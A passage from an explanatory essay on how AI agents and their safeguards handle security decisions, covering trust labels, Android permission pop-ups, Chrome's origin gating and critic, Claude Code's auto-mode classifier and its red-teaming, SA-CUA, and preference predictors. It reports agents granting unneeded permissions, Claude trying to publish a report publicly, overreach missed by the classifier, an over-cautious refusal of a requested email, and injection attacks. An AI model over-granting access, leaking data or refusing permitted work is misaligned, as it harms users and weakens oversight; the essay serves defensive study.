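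Asking users to label who may read a document raises a similar problem. Each detail in Dana's visa application is appropriate for different readers, so one label for the whole document will be too strict for some details or too loose for others.

### Why products don't offer trust labels

Wang, Li and Tian counted how people take part in agents' security decisions, both in research papers and in 21 working products, as of April 2026.

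| What people do | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Limit which tools, files or networks the agent can use | 4 | 16 |
| Approve actions during the task | 5 | 15 |
| Write rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Label data or tools as trusted | 8 | 0 |
| Give a request, which software compares with each action | 5 | 0 |

None of the 26 security plug-ins they examined offered trust labels either. They considered whether labelling is too much work, but rejected this because products hadn't adopted the designs that take less work any more than the others. Their remaining hypothesis is that labels don't fit users' mental models. On this view, people can judge whether a particular action is risky, but they don't naturally think of a data source or a tool as trusted or untrusted.

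Wang, Li and Tian had run no user studies when they proposed this, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of it. A fairly simple experiment could test it by having some people label the sources before a task and others judge the resulting actions one by one, then comparing the harmful flows each group let through.

The survey's own data weaken the hypothesis as an explanation for why companies adopted none of the eight designs. Only two of them, CaMeL and PFI, have end users assign the labels. In the rest, developers or security experts assign them, or software proposes labels for a person to check. Users' mental models can't directly explain why companies passed over a design that never shows users a label.

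The survey found zero, but it counted only labels in which a person takes part. It therefore excludes Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer, which labels data internally without showing the labels to users. Some of the other products may do something similar, since the survey relied on public documents, which might not mention internal labeling.

Lower task completion and higher costs may be more mundane explanations. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict label rules had reduced agents' completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%. With GPT-4o, the extra steps raised the average cost of a banking task from about 0.4 cents with labels only to 3.9 cents with PRUDENTIA, though the researchers hadn't tried to reduce it. A company might reasonably hesitate over an agent that costs ten times as much to run, whatever its customers think about data sources.

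The hypothesis may still be right about how people would cope if a product did ask them. Some people may think trust spreads from one source to another, which conflicts with the rules of information-flow control. A few people in Balash's survey, for example, extended their trust in Google to the apps that connected to it. Under information-flow control, trusted data becomes untrusted as soon as it mixes with untrusted data. Someone who thinks trust spreads would probably mark far too much as trusted.

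Wang, Li and Tian suggest starting users with a simple choice between trusted and untrusted sources and adding finer labels as they gain experience. This would be easier to learn, but a simple choice works worst on the sites people use most, where one page mixes the site owner's text with text from other people.

The survey's count stops in April 2026, and products may have changed since. Later research has moved towards designs that would be easier to adopt. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose corresponding author lists an address at the company Archestra, built APPA to fit into the gateways that already connect agents to their tools. It can start work before anyone has labelled every tool. It treats an unlabelled result as "unknown" and tries to determine the label only when an action depends on it. If it can't, it blocks the action.

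In APPA's benchmark tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. The people who set up the system register its rules and decide who may grant exceptions. Dana wouldn't have to label anything, though she might still receive the software's requests for exceptions.

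## Letting software draw the boundary

Requests for exceptions are still prompts that Dana would have to answer. The agent could answer them instead, since it has read the booking page and her request. This choice already arises for agents that operate phones, because Android apps request permissions in pop-ups that can appear during a task.

### When the agent answers the prompt itself

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four AI models handle these pop-ups. Each model worked through 67 ordinary tasks, such as setting an alarm, in five Android apps, and the researchers inserted a permission request at the third step. Each model did every task four times, with a different request each time, for a total of 1,072 trials.

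One request in four was for something the task needed, such as letting the clock app send notifications so the alarm would go off. The others were for extras, such as access to the microphone so the user could stop the alarm by voice. The researchers think an agent should refuse an extra or ask the user, because a person who wants an alarm hasn't agreed to give the app microphone access.

The table shows how often each model granted the requests. The last two columns give the results after the researchers added one instruction telling the agent to check whether the task required the permission.

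| Model | Extras granted | Needed permissions granted | Extras, with the instruction | Needed, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69.2% | 100.0% | 22.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen | 56.1% | 95.5% | 18.2% | 92.6% |
| Doubao | 26.8% | 74.2% | 15.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 67.6% | 2.6% | 34.9% |

A longer, four-step instruction reduced unneeded permissions to 1.5% or less for every model. But the agents then granted only 16% to 53% of the permissions they needed, which would have left many tasks unfinished.

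The agents also relied heavily on whether the app's name suited the task. In one test, a pop-up requested the user's contacts for the Calendar app in order to share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. Agents granted this request 6 times out of 41 during a music task and 43 times out of 56 during a calendar task. People made a similar mistake with Alexa when they judged a request by whether it sounded like something Alexa would do.

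Newer models may do better, but an agent that has to clear a pop-up to finish its task still has a reason to press "Allow", as Dana does. The study suggests giving the decision to a separate part of the system but didn't test that. Google and Anthropic have built products that take this approach.

### Where Chrome lets its agent go

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design. A planner model reads web pages and decides what to do next, so a malicious page can mislead it. When the planner tries to use a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. The gating function doesn't see untrusted web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly.

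Approved origins go into one of two Agent Origin Sets, which Chrome keeps for each session:

- **Read-only:** the agent may read these origins but not act on them.
- **Read-writable:** the agent may also click and type there.

The agent can send what it has read only to origins in the read-writable set. If Dana's webmail were read-only, for instance, a malicious line in one email couldn't make the agent send other emails. The model also never receives the contents of a frame from an unapproved origin. That would stop Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attacks at the first step whenever the frame was unrelated to the task. A fixed check also limits any address the model writes itself to known public ones, much as OpenAI's link check does.

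Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but probably didn't hide unrelated frames. Consistent with this, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that their attack was possible in Chrome if an injection succeeded.

Google doesn't seem to have announced the release of the read-only set since then. Code from Chromium (2025) puts the checks on moving between origins behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off. Chromium's file list also includes tests for origin gating in the main code. The gating therefore exists in code, but it is unclear how much of the full design reaches ordinary users.

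Chrome's agent has spread quickly. Google launched it as "auto browse" in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). By July, another Google agent, Gemini Spark, could work in Chrome with the user's signed-in accounts and saved credentials (Sood, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, 2026). Auto browse reached subscribers in India in October, and users still had to approve sensitive actions (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). In November, Google proposed restricted sessions in which agents would need permission before they navigate, click or run scripts (Qué!, *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome*, 2026). If users had to grant each of those permissions, they would again face constant prompts.

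### What Chrome checks, and what it asks

Chrome also checks individual actions. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each proposed action but not the web page behind it. It can veto the action if it decides that the action doesn't serve the user's stated goal. After a veto, the planner tries something else, and after repeated failures it may hand control back to the user.

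Chrome still leaves some decisions to the user. It asks before the agent visits a listed sensitive site, such as a bank or medical service, or signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Parker also says that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. The first two checks follow fixed rules, but the last depends partly on software recognising that an action is consequential.

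These protections would help Dana if a malicious email sent her agent to a site that had nothing to do with flights. They would help less with Seatchange, because a real site for changing flights and a fraudulent imitation are both relevant to her task. The gating function would need other evidence to tell them apart. Chrome also scans for scams separately, which may catch a fraudulent site.

Once seatchange.example is in the read-writable set, the sets don't distinguish between sending it a passport number and sending it a whole visa application. The critic might reject sending the application if the description it receives includes enough detail about the contents. Chrome would probably ask Dana to confirm before the agent paid for anything. But the agent would already have filled in the form by then, and a web page can read what is typed into it before anyone submits the form.

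### How Claude's auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current repository (the project's code and its history) as trusted. The user or an employer can extend this boundary to other places, such as the company's cloud storage.

Most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project, without review. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools. It ignores any standing rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as the rules for running Python that many users had written.

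The review has two stages. A fast filter allows or blocks each action, and it blocks uncertain cases. If it blocks an action, the same model then reasons through the case. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its own employees, and the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of real overreach that the review missed from 6.6% to 17%.

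The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, interfering with other people's work, and sending data to a service the user never specified. It then checks whether the user authorised the action, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should stop it, because that job might belong to a colleague.

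For some data transfers, the classifier also looks up the recipient. Before the agent sends code to another repository, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since whether an upload is a leak depends on where it goes. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the employee what to do.

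Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside the trusted boundary. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

### What the reviewer can't see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain malicious instructions. A separate scanner checks those files and pages for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

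This makes the classifier harder to fool, but it also hides where information came from. If auto mode were reviewing Dana's errand, it wouldn't see the airline's email, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had found seatchange.example there or made it up. Because Dana never mentioned Seatchange, the classifier should block the form under the rule about unspecified services, and the agent would probably ask her about it. She would face the same question as before, but after far fewer routine prompts.

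Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in the classifier by adding artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The overall rate includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of improvement.

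A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models with auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's comparable reviewer reduced their success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

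In most of the missed cases of real overreach that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. A person reading a vague request could make the same mistake. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

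### Checking a value against independent evidence

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, an agent that works with a screen, mouse and keyboard and uses software rules, rather than a model's judgment, to decide what its planner can see. It blacks out everything on the screen except the parts that the rules identify as the site's or app's own, so the planner never reads strangers' text. As in CaMeL, a second model reads the rest. The planner can't see or act on that model's output until the software has endorsed it.

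Endorsement normally means asking somebody. SA-CUA instead works in two steps:

1. A component that hasn't seen the value works out from trusted sources what it should be.
2. Ordinary code compares the two, and endorses the value only if they match.

When software compares a value with one from a trusted source, an attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of their choosing through it. The right source depends on the value. A colleague's email address can come from the user's contacts, and a program's name from a registry whose entries people have vetted. A registry offers no protection if anyone can claim a name in it.

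A false value can look exactly like a true one. In one test, the user wants to install an add-on recommended in a Reddit thread, where an attacker has posted a link to a malicious copy and several fake replies praising it. A system that lets the second model return only a link would still return the malicious one.

The table gives results with the model Qwen3.8-27B. The middle column is a version of CaMeL for agents that use a screen.

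| | Ordinary agent | CaMeL version | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False values that fooled the agent in at least one of three runs | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed despite the false values | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Desktop tasks completed, no attacker | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Web tasks completed, no attacker | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA is much more useful than the CaMeL version, but when there was no attacker it completed only a little over half as many tasks as an ordinary agent. It also used more than four times as many tokens, even when the software reused earlier processing. Many tasks failed because nothing independent could confirm what the agent had read. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets some condition when the seller's description is the only evidence of whether it does.

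Capable models still sometimes need software to enforce the boundary. The researchers tried ten of their hardest attacks on two Claude models with the normal safeguards switched on. Opus 5 resisted them all, but Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's. People misread web addresses in much the same way. Software can catch a lookalike email address by checking for an exact match in a contact list.

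SA-CUA requires the user to list trusted websites and contacts, and to describe the task clearly enough for the software to determine what counts as a match. The system rejects "follow the instructions on screen" because a stranger's text would then define the task. Listing sites once is much less work than labelling each source, but any mistake in the list persists.

If Dana had listed the airline's site, petrelair.example, as trusted, the software could check whether it links to the booking site. That would help identify Seatchange, but not determine what information Seatchange should receive. Seip and colleagues say that SA-CUA does not guarantee confidentiality, so it could confirm the right booking site and then send it the whole visa application.

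### Predicting what the user would choose

Whether to share a passport number is partly a matter of preference, and software might learn Dana's preferences from her earlier answers. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data a task might use, participants chose whether to share it always, only this time, not this time, or never. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need.

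The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. A language model used the person's earlier answers, along with their age, education and attitudes to privacy. Another program found people who had answered similarly and used their choices. Together they predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. When the predictor acted only where it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of cases and left the rest to the user.

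The predictor's 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Wu's team tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out cases where people wanted to be asked again, which are probably harder. People favoured sharing in 5,244 of the remaining 7,563 decisions, so a program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time. Unlike that program, the predictor refused to share most of the data people wanted to withhold, but it still shared 15.2% of it.

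The predictor did worst with people whose choices varied. Average accuracy was 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. It was right 49% of the time about one person who was happy to share in some areas of life and firmly against it in others. Passport documents were among the items participants disagreed on most, so other people's choices would be a poor guide to Dana's.

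A correct prediction can also repeat a user's bad decision. In the study, 97.0% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once. When a task didn't need a piece of data but the participant thought it did, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues mention a faulty travel tool that asks for a passport number for a domestic flight. If Dana has always typed hers into airline forms, the predictor will learn to share it, and she won't see the prompt that might have made her question the request.

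Such a system could reasonably settle routine cases. Participants mostly agreed about music history and hobbies, and a wrong guess about either would harm few people. Wu and his co-authors suggest leaving out the kinds of data people disagree about.

### Many prompts or a hidden reviewer

Very little of this variety has reached the settings that people see. Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and looked for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Each quality appeared in 11 or 12 of the proposals, but no proposal had all three. No team had proved that its enforcement software worked correctly.

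The commercial agents mostly made users choose between answering frequent prompts and letting an AI model review actions, with little way to see or adjust what the model did. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was relatively open about its reviewer, which had its own setting and was off by default. But the setting covered every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have the reviewer approve web searches and still be asked about email.

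Claude's chatbot was less transparent. When it created an email draft without asking under the "Needs approval" setting, the screen didn't show that a model had made the decision. The researchers found out from a technical record in the browser, which marked the action as needing no approval. ChatGPT used AI checks to refuse more requests. It declined to send an email that the researchers had requested because the wording resembled a prompt injection.

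A hidden reviewer can do harm even when it decides well, because it gives people the wrong mental model. If Dana selects "Needs approval" and sees no prompt, she will reasonably conclude that the agent hasn't done anything that needed approval.

The comparison covers only five agents over a few weeks, and the researchers couldn't inspect the companies' internal software. Claude Code's auto mode, which users can turn on and off, shows that an AI reviewer needn't be secret. But Michael and Roesner class it with the other AI reviewers because users can't see much of how it decides.

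### Whether software can know what the user wants

All these designs have to compare an action with what the user intended. Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that only people can supply that intention, and they give five reasons:

1. Requests are imprecise. "Fix this bug" doesn't settle which files the agent may change.
2. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, and no model can work it out.
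3. An attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the model that checks it.
4. A rule such as "read only files in this folder" is more reliable than a model's guess about which files are relevant.
5. None of the 21 products they examined checked actions against the user's request, although companies had every reason to automate the work.

Products have made the fifth reason largely out of date. Google announced Chrome's critic in December 2025, before the survey's cut-off in April 2026, so the survey probably left Chrome out or classified the critic differently. Auto mode, whose classifier makes a similar check, has since become the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

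The third reason still holds, but both companies have partly addressed it by hiding untrusted text from the reviewer. An attacker can now reach the reviewer only through the actions the agent proposes. This leaves much less opportunity for an attack, but a proposed action can still include an address or a command that the attacker wrote. SA-CUA reduces the opportunity further because the final comparison involves no model.

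The fourth reason depends on what people are expressing. A rule about one folder is clear, and software can enforce it exactly. Pressing "Allow" also expresses intent directly, in a sense, but people in Yan's study often approved actions they had earlier said an agent should never take. A model that compares each action with the original request may sometimes match a person's wishes better than their own clicks do.

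The first two reasons are the hardest to answer, and Anthropic's results support them. Its classifier mostly failed where the user's request was ambiguous, and a more capable model would have to interpret the same words. That model could guess better, since most people who ask for a tidy-up don't want their history erased. But it couldn't tell from "rebook my flight" whether Dana minds giving a contractor her passport number when the form doesn't require it.

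Wang, Li and Tian still see a role for AI models. They suggest that before the task begins, a model could look for such gaps and ask about them while the user is still thinking about what she wants. Dana's agent might ask, "If a booking site has an optional box for your passport number, should I leave it empty?" She could answer without knowing anything about web addresses or airline contracts, and the software would have an instruction it could check.
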